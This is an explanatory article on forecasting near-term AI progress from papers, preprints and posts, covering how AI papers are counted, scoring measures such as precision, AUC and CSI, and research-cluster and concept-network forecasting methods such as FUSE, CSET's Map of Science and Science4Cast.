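# Forecasting Near-Term AI Progress from Publications and Online Discussion

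## What is being forecast, and what papers and posts can show

Forecasters of near-term AI progress use public material to estimate what AI researchers and AI systems will do over the next few months or years. Their sources include journal and conference papers, preprints (papers posted publicly, usually on the server arXiv, before or without peer review), code repositories on sites such as GitHub, and social media posts. Some forecasters count papers by topic to see where a field is heading, while others estimate the probability that a specific event will happen by a given date.

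An example of a dated event is whether, by 31 October 2027, an AI system that anyone can buy access to will reproduce the headline number of at least half of 100 papers picked at random from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The system gets the text of each paper, a fixed computing budget and no human help.

A paper could supply a measurement. Suppose a research group tried a similar task this summer and its system succeeded on 30 papers out of 100. If the set-up matches the question (no access to the original code, no human help, and the same tolerance for slightly different numbers), the forecaster knows that at least one system could do this much by the summer. Two such papers a year apart, with the same test, give a rate of change. The failures are also informative, because a system that ran out of computing budget is closer to success than one that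 misread the method.

A repository with the system's code would let the forecaster run it on ten papers that its authors did not choose, which is probably the easiest way to check the 30 percent. Its issue page would show where other users got stuck. The existence of a repository is weak evidence by itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5.58 million AI projects on GitHub in 2025, of which 206,880, under 4 percent, had at least ten stars (a star is roughly a user's bookmark).

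Posts are often the earliest evidence available, but also the weakest. A researcher who posts that a new model reproduced her latest paper overnight has reported one success out of an unknown number of attempts. Her post is still useful because a forecaster can learn from it which model to test, perhaps months before anyone writes a paper about the model.

None of this settles the question, which is about the best system on sale in October 2027. Quite possibly nobody outside the company building that system has seen it yet.

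### Four targets

The same subject yields four different forecasts. The first is about a research topic, such as whether the number of papers on automated reproduction will grow next year. The second is about a paper's influence, such as whether the paper with the 30 percent result will collect many citations. The third is about the success of a method, such as whether that paper's technique, say having a second model check the code, will beat the alternatives when other groups try it. The fourth is about capability, such as whether some system will pass the 50 percent mark by the stated date. Different things drive these outcomes, so skill at forecasting one gives little reason to expect skill at forecasting another.

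The number of papers on a topic depends on how many people work on it and how fast they can write. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, fitted a growth trend to each field's monthly arXiv submissions from January 2022 to November 2025, then measured how far the next ten months departed from it. Contaldi, a physicist, directed an AI model that did the analysis and wrote the first draft, so the figures would benefit from an independent check. Papers with no computer science listing ran 17 percent above trend. In mathematics, such papers rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Contaldi points out that the break follows the late-2025 release of models that can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

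Submissions in cs.CL, arXiv's category for research on language processing, meanwhile ran 21 percent below trend. They still grew 19 percent on the year before, but the earlier trend had been 44 percent. Someone who used growth in language-processing papers to gauge what language models can do would have seen a slowdown in the same months when, if Contaldi's reading is right, the models became good enough to change how mathematicians produce papers. His reading is uncertain because it rests on timing, and in the one survey he found, mathematicians had the lowest uptake of a popular agentic coding tool.

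Raw growth can also make a topic look more successful than it is. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) covers five large AI conferences and finds that, in a single year during 2023–2025, their number of accepted papers rose by more than the total they accepted in 2017. Most topics grow when the field is growing that fast, so a useful forecast predicts whether a topic will grow faster than the field.

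Citations measure a paper's usefulness to other authors. Researchers cite datasets, surveys and the rival methods they mean to beat, and they may stop citing a technique once it has become a standard part of their software. Citation counts also depend on which papers the data covers. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) builds its network from 36,113 ICLR submissions and keeps only the citations between them. This design is sensible for studying one conference, but it cannot show what a paper did for a company's product.

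Inferring capability from a method is no more reliable. A method can outperform every alternative in its authors' tests and then fail at the scale of a commercial model, or work at that scale but cost too much to run. Capability can also rise without any new published method, when a company trains on more data or with more computing power. Forecasters must also get the date right, and may correctly predict that a technique will eventually work but be wrong that it will work by 2027.

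### From experiment to public discussion

How old a result is when the public sees it depends on decisions by several people. At the leading laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a result begins as an internal experiment. The experiment may last days or months, and outsiders rarely learn when it happened. Management decides whether and when to release a model that uses the result, often months later, and may keep the technique secret. The company alone decides what goes into the technical report, which describes the model and its test scores and usually comes out on release day or within weeks.

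If the researchers also want to post a preprint, they generally need their employer's consent and then approval from arXiv's volunteer moderators, who check that a submission belongs to the field but do not referee it. Most papers go online within one or two working days, though a paper that fits no category well can wait for weeks. Contaldi reports that arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month since 1 October 2026 because of a rise in thin, fragmented and machine-written submissions. Prolific groups may now have to post later or somewhere else.

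Reviewers and a programme committee must approve a conference paper before it is published. ICLR's submissions close around the end of September, decisions follow about four months later, and the conference is about seven months after the deadline. ICLR accepted between 26 and 33 percent of submissions from 2017 to 2025, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, and the 2025 conference drew 11,663 submissions. Authors who resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere wait months more. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, put the gap between preprint and peer-reviewed publication at months or years.

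Online discussion needs nobody's permission. Authors often announce a preprint on X the day it appears, and the first replies come within hours.

Many results skip stages or go through them in a different order. A university group usually has no model to release and starts with the preprint. A company may release a model with only a blog post. Rumours can circulate before a release, and ICLR puts submissions on a public review site, where a paper may appear before it reaches arXiv. Some papers never reach arXiv. *Is AI eating software?*, an analysis by the British innovation foundation Nesta, found just over 55 percent of the 2017 papers from the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) on arXiv. For ICLR, *Catalyst Papers* matched 77 percent of submissions to Semantic Scholar, a database that indexes arXiv directly. The unmatched submissions were concentrated among rejected papers that their authors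 had never posted as preprints.

A forecaster should date a result by its first public appearance. A paper presented at ICLR in April mostly describes experiments that ended the previous September, on models that are at least seven months old by the time of the conference.

### Finding and counting AI papers

Before counting AI papers or searching them for signals, an analyst has to decide which papers are about AI. arXiv's own category labels, which authors choose and moderators check, are easy to use but can miss relevant papers. Nesta searched for papers on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind most of today's AI, using a topic model (an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together). It identified 10,674 deep-learning papers among 116,730, spread across categories such as computer vision, sound and language. Deep learning was less prominent in the "Artificial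 Intelligence" category, cs.AI, which leaned towards older symbolic and probabilistic approaches and conceptual papers, so an analyst who followed only that category would have missed most of the decade's main development.

Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, compared four ways of finding AI papers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University:

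- Keyword search looks for any of 104 English or 35 Chinese terms in titles and abstracts.
- "Fields of study" scores a paper's text by its closeness to descriptions of each discipline.
- The arXiv classifier is a language model that the team trained on arXiv's labels, counting six categories as AI.
- The cluster method uses research clusters, groups of papers that cite one another unusually often, and accepts every paper in a cluster where AI papers form the majority.

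The team scored each method on precision (the share of the papers it picks that are about AI) and recall (the share of all AI papers that it picks).

| Method | Precision, arXiv papers | Recall, arXiv papers | Recall, papers at 13 top AI conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Fields of study | 80% | 64% | 44% |
| Research clusters | 89% | 72% | 76% |
| arXiv classifier | 89% | 87% | 81% |

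The comparison favors the classifier because it learned from the same kind of labels used to score the methods, and its training data included many of the conference papers. Still, a fixed keyword list clearly gets worse when a new topic takes off. The team drew up its list in 2019 and 2020, and it includes "restricted Boltzmann machine" but neither "transformer" nor "language model". The totals also depend on the method. Of 72 million publications of all kinds, at least one method flagged 5 million as AI, and all four flagged about 595,000.

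Yearly volume therefore depends on what one counts. ArXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 new computer science articles for that year, plus 15,395 cross-listed from other fields. The new articles are nearly half of the 284,000 that arXiv added in all subjects, a total from an interview with the archive published by FQxI, a research foundation. Only some of the computer science articles are about AI. For 2025, Maganur and Kejriwal retrieved 44,832 papers labelled cs.AI, including papers with a different main category. That is more than 120 a day, and compares with 12,520 papers for all of 2021. Adding machine learning (cs.LG) and language (cs.CL) papers to the total would count many papers twice, because authors may list a paper under several categories.

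Counts of AI publications vary widely with how broadly the term is defined. Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024, including about 62,500 in preprint repositories. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 12,026 papers at five leading conferences in 2024, up from 1,206 ten years earlier.

### Scoring a forecast

Precision and recall apply to forecasts as well as searches. In a made-up example, a forecaster considers ten new methods, each on the day its first preprint appears, and estimates the probability that a leading laboratory will report using the method within twelve months. The forecaster flags a method if that probability is 50 percent or more.

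| Method | Probability | Flagged | Did it happen? | Months until it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes | yes | 4 |
| B | 80% | yes | no | – |
| C | 70% | yes | yes | 9 |
| D | 60% | yes | no | – |
| E | 40% | no | yes | 11 |
| F | 30% | no | no | – |
| G | 20% | no | no | – |
| H | 15% | no | no | – |
| I | 10% | no | no | – |
| J | 5% | no | no | – |

The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in the relevant class of cases, before considering any specific evidence. Here it is 3 in 10, or 30 percent, although a forecaster working in advance would have to estimate it from earlier methods. Two of the four flagged methods succeeded, so precision is 50 percent, compared with the 30 percent that random flagging would average. Those two were among three successes in total, so recall is 67 percent. Lead time is the interval between a signal becoming public and the development it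 points to. It was four months for A and nine for C. The interval for E was eleven months, but the forecaster did not flag it, so the forecast gave no warning of its success.

AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the forecaster ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Three successes and seven failures make 21 pairs. A outranks all seven failures, C outranks six and E outranks five, so the AUC is 18/21, or 0.86. Random ranking would average 0.5.

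A forecast with an AUC of 0.86 can still be useless. If a forecaster with the same hit rate (two in three successes) and false-alarm rate (two in seven failures) assessed 1,000 methods of which only 10 succeed, it would flag about 7 successes and 283 failures. Precision would drop from 50 percent to roughly 2 percent, while the AUC could stay the same. AUC also depends only on how the methods are ranked, not on the size of the probabilities. Halving every probability in the table would leave the ranking unchanged, but no method would then reach the 50 percent line.

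If the forecaster did all this in 2026 for preprints from 2023, using only what was public on each preprint's date, she would be running a backtest, which makes forecasts from past data alone and compares them with what happened next. Backtests are quick and need few resources, but they are easy to spoil. Using a citation count from 2025, or a language model trained on text about the outcome, brings in later information. This fault is called data leakage, and it makes the forecaster look more accurate than she is.

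All of these measures need a batch of forecasts, so they suit research topics, papers and methods, which come in the hundreds or thousands. The question about reproducing ICLR papers by October 2027 will produce a single yes or no, which is not enough to tell whether a forecaster who said 40 percent was skilled or lucky.

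## Forecasting which research topics will grow

Topic growth is the easiest of the four targets to forecast in bulk, because the outcome is a count of papers from the same databases as the evidence. A forecaster can score 100,000 topics in one run and check every forecast three years later. Much of this work grew out of a US intelligence programme.

### FUSE and the search for emerging terms

From 2011 to 2017, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). IARPA wanted software that would read papers and patents in English and Chinese and point analysts to growing technical areas. The programme was based on the hypothesis that emerging technologies leave traces in the public literature.

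FUSE's main difficulty was deciding what would count as success. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020), which FUSE's founding manager co-wrote, recounts that the programme compared its rankings first with expert opinion and then with how often researchers later used the terms it had picked. Growth rates based on small counts were unstable (a term that goes from two papers to six has tripled), and the programme had trouble keeping data leakage out of its training. It eventually adopted a standard from weather forecasting. Forecasters who warn of a major storm three days ahead are right about one time in three, and they miss about half of the storms that occur. A research forecast would therefore pass if it had precision of at least 33 percent and recall of at least 50 percent.

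One line of work under FUSE tracked words. Suominen and Newman (2017), in *Exploring the fundamential conceptual units of technical emergence*, chose the noun phrase as their unit, because almost every database of papers or patents contains noun phrases, while a paper may need up to five years to collect many citations. They judge a phrase by four criteria:

- Novelty: the phrase is missing from earlier slices of the data.
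- Persistence: authors keep using it, which filters out passing fashions.
- Community: people outside the group that coined it take it up. Use by the inventor's own students and postdocs is weaker evidence.
- Growth: it appears more often over time.

*An indicator of technical emergence* (Carley, Newman and colleagues, 2018) then presented a script that computes a family of such indicators for any topic.

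The criteria conflict slightly, because waiting for a phrase to persist delays its detection. Old words with new meanings are also a problem, and AI has many of them ("attention", "transformer", "agent"). Suominen and Newman add that the approach cannot distinguish good ideas from bad ones.

### From papers to a forecast

The more heavily tested approach counts papers in clusters. It follows the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who pictured science as many small communities, perhaps a hundred people each, that work on a shared problem and cite one another. The procedure, in the version of Klavans and colleagues and the later one of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), runs as follows:

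1. Collect the papers. Klavans and colleagues took 38.7 million documents from Scopus, a commercial database. CSET merges several databases and removes the duplicates.
2. Join them. A citation from one paper to another makes a link. Since December 2025 CSET has also linked papers whose titles and abstracts resemble each other.
3. Form research clusters. An algorithm looks for groups with many more links inside them than chance would produce. Both versions end with roughly 92,000 clusters covering all of science.
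4. Compute the indicators for each cluster, using data up to the forecast year.
5. Combine the indicators into a score, rank the clusters and flag those at the top.
6. Wait three years and count papers again.

Growth here means growth in a cluster's share of all papers published in a year. Klavans and colleagues measure it from the peak year, the year up to the forecast date in which that share was highest:

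annual growth = (share in target year ÷ share in peak year)^(1 ÷ years between them) − 1

Measuring growth from the earlier peak avoids mistaking a rebound for growth. In one example, a cluster's share dipped for two years and then recovered. It grew 14.8 percent a year measured from the bottom of the dip, but only 6.3 percent a year from the earlier peak.

They call a cluster's growth exceptional when its share of the world's papers grows by more than 8 percent a year. The threshold comes from business portfolio analysis, which uses 10 percent revenue growth to separate promising markets from the rest. The world's output of papers grows by about 2 percent a year, so 8 percent growth in share means about 10 percent growth in papers. A cluster with 100 papers this year would need about 134 in three years to meet the threshold.

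This criterion is easy for AI clusters to meet. It uses a cluster's share of all science, and AI is growing so fast that a cluster can pass just by keeping pace with the field.

The team tested ten indicators: four measured a cluster's stage of life, three its presence in leading journals, and three its size. They kept four, and size added almost nothing. They set the weights with a probit regression, which turns a weighted sum of the indicators into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

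For example, one of their clusters covers software-defined networks, which are computer networks whose traffic a central program controls. The forecast uses data up to 2014. "Stage" is 1 ÷ (forecast year − peak year + 1). This cluster's share was highest in 2014, so its stage is 1. If the share had peaked in 2011, the stage would be 1/4. The team then converts each indicator into standard deviations above or below the average cluster, which turns the 1 into 3.47.

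| Indicator | What it measures | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | How recently the cluster's share peaked | 3.47 | 0.292 | 1.013 |
| Paper vitality | How young its papers are | 5.03 | 0.473 | 2.379 |
| Change in reference vitality | Whether its authors have begun citing newer work | 0.54 | 0.100 | 0.054 |
| Top-journal papers | How many papers it has in 250 leading journals | 3.12 | 0.113 | 0.353 |
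| Score | | | | 3.80 |

This was the highest score of any computing cluster that year. By 2017 the cluster's share had grown by 45.9 percent a year, roughly tripling. Seven of the next nine computing clusters also passed the 8 percent threshold. The other two, on monitoring household appliances and on the energy use of mobile networks, fell well short, at 4.4 and −1.0 percent.

A topic's measured growth depends on where the clustering algorithm draws its boundary. When the team rebuilt their clusters in 2019 with a newer algorithm and more data, the cluster labelled "software defined networks" grew by 24.7 percent a year over the same three years, about half the rate first measured. The forecast was still right. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, caution that citation clusters do not correspond neatly to specific topics.

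### How well the scores predicted growth

To reduce precision and recall to one number, Klavans and colleagues use the Critical Success Index, another loan from meteorology:

CSI = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses)

A forecaster who gives three storm warnings, gets one right and misses one other storm scores 1 ÷ (1 + 2 + 1), or 25 percent, which is the FUSE benchmark. The index ignores days when no storm was forecast and none came, because counting them would inflate the score of any forecast of a rare event.

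The scores met the FUSE benchmarks in six of nine broad fields and were particularly good in computing. Only about 5 percent of computing clusters (172 of 3,261) went on to grow exceptionally, but 42.9 percent of the flagged clusters did, and the flagged clusters included 64.5 percent of all those that grew exceptionally. In the computing discipline that covers vision and language, 50.8 percent of flagged clusters grew exceptionally. The scores fell short in the social sciences and sustainability research, where the authors suspect that popular media would give earlier signals.

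Their abstract reports that ten of eleven computing disciplines passed. The team got that result by "forecasting" from 2014 with clusters built in 2019. Later citations had helped determine which papers were grouped together, so some future information leaked into the forecast. With the team's older clusters, built on data up to 2012 and then extended, nine of eleven passed. The leak made little difference at the discipline level, but the result from the older clusters is better evidence.

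Two features of the test probably inflate the method's results more. The team flagged one and a half times as many clusters as grew exceptionally, but no one knows in advance how many will grow that much. They also left out clusters with fewer than 20 papers in the forecast year. With those included, neither set of clusters reached 25 percent in any year.

A simpler rule provides a baseline for these scores. Among the larger clusters in 2013, 5,397 had their highest share so far that year, and 967 of these went on to grow exceptionally, out of 1,177 that did so in total. Flagging all 5,397 would have given a precision of 18 percent, a recall of 82 percent and a CSI of about 17 percent. The full score does better, though much of its accuracy comes from the tendency of growing clusters to keep growing.

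### CSET's forecasts for AI

Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, applied the published weights to a much larger collection of 104.9 million papers from four databases, one of them Chinese. They scored the 55,975 clusters that had at least 20 papers in the past year and forecast extreme growth between May 2020 and May 2023 for the top 2,000. These included 161 (27 percent) of the 600 clusters in which most papers were about AI, compared with under 4 percent of clusters in general.

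Such totals depend on definitions. CSET elsewhere counts 597 AI-related clusters forecast to have extreme growth, because there it includes any cluster with more than 10 percent AI papers and flags about twice as many clusters overall.

Rahkovsky and colleagues backtested the method on three earlier periods, running the clustering algorithm nine times for each because its results are partly random. The CSI averaged 17 percent for all clusters and 19 percent for AI clusters, below the FUSE benchmark. They attribute the lower scores to less complete citation links between the merged databases. The CSI for AI clusters ranged from 8 to 43 percent, mainly because each run produced a different set of them. A forecaster could not have known whether the run behind the 161 forecasts was one of the more accurate ones.

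The forecast period ended more than three years ago, but nobody seems to have published a cluster-by-cluster check. Some of the flagged clusters look like good picks. "Text completion" and "neural conversation models" were among the top five in language processing, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, within the forecast period. However, the forecast was about each cluster's share of the world's papers, which ChatGPT's success does not measure.

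*Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* is the closest thing to an evaluation of these forecasts. It comes from CSET's own public data site, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), whose Map of Science is a tool for browsing research clusters, and it reports that the model's precision over time was only about 10 percent. At that rate, about 16 of the 161 forecasts would have come true, although the AI clusters may well have done better than average. In ETO's newer data, just under 9 percent of clusters had extreme growth. If the base rate was anywhere near that for the older forecasts, the model did little better than picking clusters at random.

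### The newer Map of Science model

ETO has therefore replaced the probit regression with a small neural network that uses 141 indicators instead of four. The new inputs include a cluster's past publication counts, its mix of preprints and review articles, its age and the number of countries that collaborate on it. ETO trained the network on forecasts from 2015 to 2022, the last year with an available three-year outcome.

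Because fewer than 9 percent of clusters grow extremely fast, a network could be right more than 91 percent of the time by always predicting "no". ETO counters this by repeating the positive examples in the training data until the two classes are balanced, a technique called upsampling. It rightly leaves the test data at their natural proportions, since real-world data are also unbalanced. Upsampling makes extremely fast growth far more common in training than in use, so the network tends to flag too many clusters unless someone adjusts the cut-off.

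ETO trained the network on 80 percent of the clusters and tested it on the other 20 percent, finding "huge gains in predictive power" over a probit model. Each cluster can supply up to eight forecasts with overlapping outcomes. Splitting the data by cluster prevents the network from training on a cluster's 2016 forecast and then being tested on its 2017 forecast, when part of the 2017 outcome would already have been in the training data.

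But the training and test clusters cover the same years. Suppose ChatGPT's release set off a rush of papers on language models in 2023. A network trained on most of the clusters would learn that young clusters with many preprints grew quickly after 2022, and would predict the same for the test clusters. Nobody making forecasts in 2022 could have known this. The test therefore measures how well the network predicts growth in clusters it hasn't seen, during years its training data covers, but its users want forecasts for 2026 to 2028.

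Splitting by topic can be the harder test. In *What's next?*, Ofer, Kaufman and Linial (2023) forecast the popularity of 125 mostly biomedical topics five years ahead. Their best model accounted for 99 percent of the variation in popularity when they held back later years, but 75 percent when they held back whole topics, because it then lacked information on how popular each topic usually was. Even so, the split by cluster weakens ETO's test for the purpose that matters here. A stricter test would train on forecasts up to 2019, whose outcomes were known by the end of 2022, then forecast from 2022 and compare the results with 2025. Until someone does this, the reported gains are probably best read as an upper limit.

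### Two simpler methods

Ofer and colleagues measure a topic's popularity as its papers per 100,000 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Their model explains 99 percent of the variation in popularity, only slightly more than the 97 percent explained by simple extrapolation from popularity five years earlier, because popular topics tend to stay popular. Percentage change in popularity is much harder to forecast. Extrapolation explains almost none of the variation in it, and their best model explains 45 percent. The model also predicted the direction of change correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a baseline that benefits from most topics having grown.

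Besides past popularity, the model uses patents and the topic's name, which a language model converts into numbers. Its most interesting input is the ratio of review articles to original research. Topics with a high ratio tended to decline, probably because people write reviews when a field has matured. This pattern would be easy to check for in AI by counting surveys.

The authors acknowledge two weaknesses that limit what the results prove. They chose topics that are active today, which leaves out those that faded, and the language model was trained on text up to 2018, which may have revealed which names would become important. For AI, a further problem is that PubMed omits conference proceedings and preprint archives, where most AI research appears. Still, from 2017 data the model correctly predicted growth by 2022 for "machine learning" and "graph neural network". It also predicted a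 decline for influenza, but the Covid pandemic began during the forecast period.

Eger, Li and colleagues (2019) used no forecasting model at all. They collected about 17,000 arXiv papers on machine learning and language from June 2017 to December 2018, and compared each paper's citations with those of papers posted within ten days of it:

z = (the paper's citations − average citations of its contemporaries) ÷ standard deviation

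The comparison allows a new paper to rank above an older one with more citations. The paper on BERT, Google's language model from October 2018, had only 20 citations by the end of the year, but its z-score of 12.0 put it second among the language papers, ahead of a paper with 261 citations in third place. The method also produces odd rankings. The top paper was the report of a competition on detecting implicit emotions in text, and perhaps many of its 18 citations came from the competitors.

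One author then sorted the top 100 papers in each field by hand. Text generation dominated the language papers, while reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and adversarial methods led in machine learning. Eger and colleagues predicted that these would remain the leading topics in the short and medium term. They also speculated that "text representations", which turn words or sentences into lists of numbers, would gradually lose importance.

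They were right about text generation, which grew more than almost anyone expected. By the first half of 2023, the most cited papers, adjusted for age, were the reports on the language models LLaMA, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. The speculation about text representations was early at best. BERT is a text-representation model, and work derived from it dominated language research for the next few years before generation took over. Klavans and colleagues, also using data up to 2018, included "word embedding", a form of text representation, among their ten strongest growth forecasts in AI. Two sensible methods, applied to data from the same period, thus gave opposite forecasts for closely related topics.

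Reinforcement learning remained important, as Eger and colleagues expected, but largely through language models, and they had left open whether it suited language at all. Only 5 percent of their leading language papers mentioned it. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT on human preferences, and from 2024 several companies used it to train models that reason at length before answering. Image generation, another of their picks, also flourished, though researchers largely replaced the adversarial networks that had led the list with diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise. Attacks on AI systems and defences against them remained an active research topic but did not dominate the field.

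Overall, the predictions were good on topics and poor on methods. They are hard to score because they had no numbers or dates, and because in most fields it is safe to predict that what leads now will lead for a while.

### What these forecasts cannot see

A method that forecasts the growth of clusters can't forecast a new topic until it has a cluster, and new clusters appear late. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its cluster data, ETO doesn't use papers less than 1,000 days old to draw the clusters. It last redrew them in December 2025, so the current clusters are based on papers from before about March 2023. ETO assigns newer papers to the existing cluster they connect to most strongly and creates no new clusters between redrawings. Research that began in 2024, such as the training of reasoning models, therefore has no cluster of its own, and its papers are counted in older, related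 clusters.

The same rule can make a forecast come true for the wrong reason. If papers on diffusion models cite papers on adversarial networks often enough, the algorithm may group them together, and a cluster named after adversarial networks will grow even as work on that method declines. An analyst has to read some of the cluster's papers to notice this. Concept networks, which link technical ideas instead of papers, are one attempt to spot a combination of ideas before anyone has written about it.

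Delays in the data add to the problem. ETO's *Documentation* for the Map of Science advises caution with figures from the last one to two years, and notes that the map lacks unpublished research and papers available only in China-based journals. Klavans and colleagues consider such forecasts best made three to four years ahead and do not recommend them for less than two years ahead. Many questions about near-term AI progress will resolve before then.

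Even a correct growth forecast is little help in predicting what AI systems will be able to do. "Nature-inspired optimization", a family of search algorithms modelled on natural systems such as ant colonies, ranked fifth among the computing forecasts for 2014 and grew as forecast, by 17.9 percent a year. But the best-known AI advances of those years, in image recognition, translation and the game of Go, came from deep learning. Neither of the two top-ten lists for computing in 2014, from the older clusters or the rebuilt ones, contains a cluster labelled as deep learning or neural networks. Some may have ranked lower, since the method flagged around 260 computing clusters that year. Still, a reader who used the top of the list to predict new capabilities would have expected better mobile networks. Convolutional neural networks, the technique behind much of the progress in image recognition,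 appear in third place in the 2018 list for AI, with 4,238 papers that year.

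## Forecasting which ideas researchers will take up next

Many ideas begin when someone combines a known technique with a problem nobody has tried it on, before there are enough papers to form a research cluster. Forecasters have looked for such combinations in networks of technical concepts and, more recently, have asked language models to describe future papers. These forecasts do not cover whether an idea will work.

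### Science4Cast and concept networks

A concept network is a graph whose nodes are technical concepts and whose links join concepts that appear in the same paper. For example, "diffusion model" and "tax law" have no link until an abstract mentions both. Methods forecast new combinations by predicting which missing links will appear.

Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, describe Science4Cast, a 2021 competition that applied this idea to AI research. It worked as follows:

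1. The organisers collected the titles and abstracts of 143,000 arXiv papers from 1992 to 2020, in four categories covering AI and machine learning.
2. A keyword-extraction program proposed phrases, and the organisers removed by hand those that were not concepts. This left 64,719.
3. They linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the same title or abstract, and dated each link by the paper. The result was almost 18 million links, or about 553 per concept.
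4. They gave contestants the network as it stood at the end of 2017, with a million randomly chosen pairs of unlinked concepts. Contestants ranked the pairs by how likely each was to gain a link by 2020.

The check in step 2 was imperfect. "Real world", "experimental result" and "large scale" are among the ten best-connected concepts, but a link to any of them gives no information about research.

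After the competition, Krenn and colleagues compared the leading methods on a larger set of tasks, with horizons of one, three and five years. The best AUC was 0.93 for new links and above 0.99 for pairs that went on to appear together in at least three papers. They find the second score puzzlingly high. One likely reason is that such pairs nearly always join two popular concepts, while a random pair usually joins two obscure ones, so the pairs are easy to distinguish.

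### Why hand-built features won

The top-ranked method combined two models, a large set of small decision trees and a neural network for graphs. Its designers chose the models' features (measurements of the network) by hand. These included how many neighbours each concept had, how much the two concepts' neighbours overlapped, and how these numbers had changed over time.

One entry used no machine learning. It scored each pair of concepts by how many common neighbours it had (concepts already linked to both) and came close to the best methods. Even adding up the two concepts' link counts beat some of the trained models. The end-to-end methods, which learned their own features, did worse. One of them converted each year's network into 128 numbers per concept and trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) on the sequence.

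Krenn and colleagues call this result surprising and do not explain it, but their data suggest a reason. The network grows mainly because well-connected concepts gain still more links, so simple counts of neighbours contain most of the useful information. If a designer supplies these counts, the model does not have to learn them. The model would also have few examples of new links to learn from, since only 1 to 3 percent of the candidate pairs become linked, and a concept with no links yet has no position in the network to learn from. One team gave each new concept the average features of other recently added concepts, which raised its model's AUC by about 0.02.

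Hand-built features did not always do better. Andrades and Ñanculef (2022), in *A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers*, trained a graph neural network on the concepts immediately surrounding each pair. To save memory, they discarded 65 percent of those concepts and all timing information. Their entry scored 0.877 in the competition, against 0.879 for the organisers' baseline, which used 15 hand-built features. On an older snapshot, from 2014 to 2017, it scored 0.805 against 0.732 for a slightly modified baseline. Its lead was larger on pairs in which one concept had no links, the case closest to a new idea entering the field.

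That older snapshot also shows a flaw in the benchmark. In 80 percent of its test pairs, at least one concept had no links at the end of 2014, which implies that more than half of the 64,719 concepts had none. By 2019, all but 1,247 had at least one. The organisers drew up the list of concepts from papers up to 2020, so it included phrases that entered AI research only after 2014. A forecaster in 2014 would not have had that list. Krenn and colleagues ran extra tests to rule out data leakage, but this leak comes from the way the benchmark was designed.

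Even a perfect forecast of links would show only that two phrases will appear in the same abstract, not how researchers will combine the two concepts or whether anyone will care. The method also cannot identify concepts that are not yet on its list.

### Adding citations to the target

*Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) presents Impact4Cast, which tries to predict which new combinations of concepts will matter, as measured by citations. It uses a network of 37,960 concepts built from 21 million papers, in which each link carries the citations of the papers that created it. The concepts come from quantum physics and optics, so the results test the approach but don't directly show how well it works for AI.

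Gu and Krenn described each unlinked pair of concepts with 141 features: 41 measure the pair's place in the network, and 100 measure citations to papers on the two concepts. They trained a neural network on pairs that had no link in 2016 to predict which would collect at least 100 citations by 2019. They then applied it to ten million random pairs that had no link in 2019 and checked its predictions against the outcomes in 2022, which gave an AUC of 0.948.

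The method ranks a pair that reached 100 citations above one that did not about 95% of the time. But nearly all the pairs that fell short were never joined in any paper, and the average pair in the test received 0.029 citations. Much of the score therefore reflects the method's ability to tell plausible combinations from absurd ones. The overlap between the two concepts' neighbours alone gave an AUC of 0.888, without any citation data.

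Gu and Krenn also ran a harder test using only pairs that gained a link. The method had to separate pairs with at most 5 citations from those with at least 100, and the AUC fell to about 0.67. This is the better estimate of how well the method predicts impact, but it is still generous because the test left out pairs with 6 to 99 citations.

### What a high AUC hides

Suppose a method finds 90 percent of the pairs of concepts that will become linked and wrongly flags 10 percent of those that won't. If 1 pair in 1,000 becomes linked, then in a million pairs the method correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 future links and wrongly flags 99,900 of the other 999,000 pairs. Its precision is 900 ÷ 100,800, or about 0.9 percent, so a researcher would check about 112 flagged pairs for every real link. Gu and Krenn's method comes near the assumed rates. For a threshold of ten citations, one possible cut-off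 finds 83 percent of the successes and wrongly flags 10 percent of the failures.

The table shows the same method at four base rates:

| Share of pairs that succeed | Successes flagged, per million pairs | Failures flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 27,000 | 97,000 | 21.8% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 0.03% | 270 | 99,970 | 0.3% |

The top two rows show the two ends of the range in Science4Cast. The bottom row is roughly the most favourable case for Impact4Cast at a threshold of 100 citations. If the average pair has 0.029 citations, at most 0.029 ÷ 100 of all pairs, about 3 in 10,000, can have reached that threshold.

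The method would need to cut its false-positive rate from 10 percent to about 0.09 percent to reach 50 percent precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. AUC is a poor measure of performance at such a low false-positive rate, because it averages over all cut-offs, including many that nobody would use.

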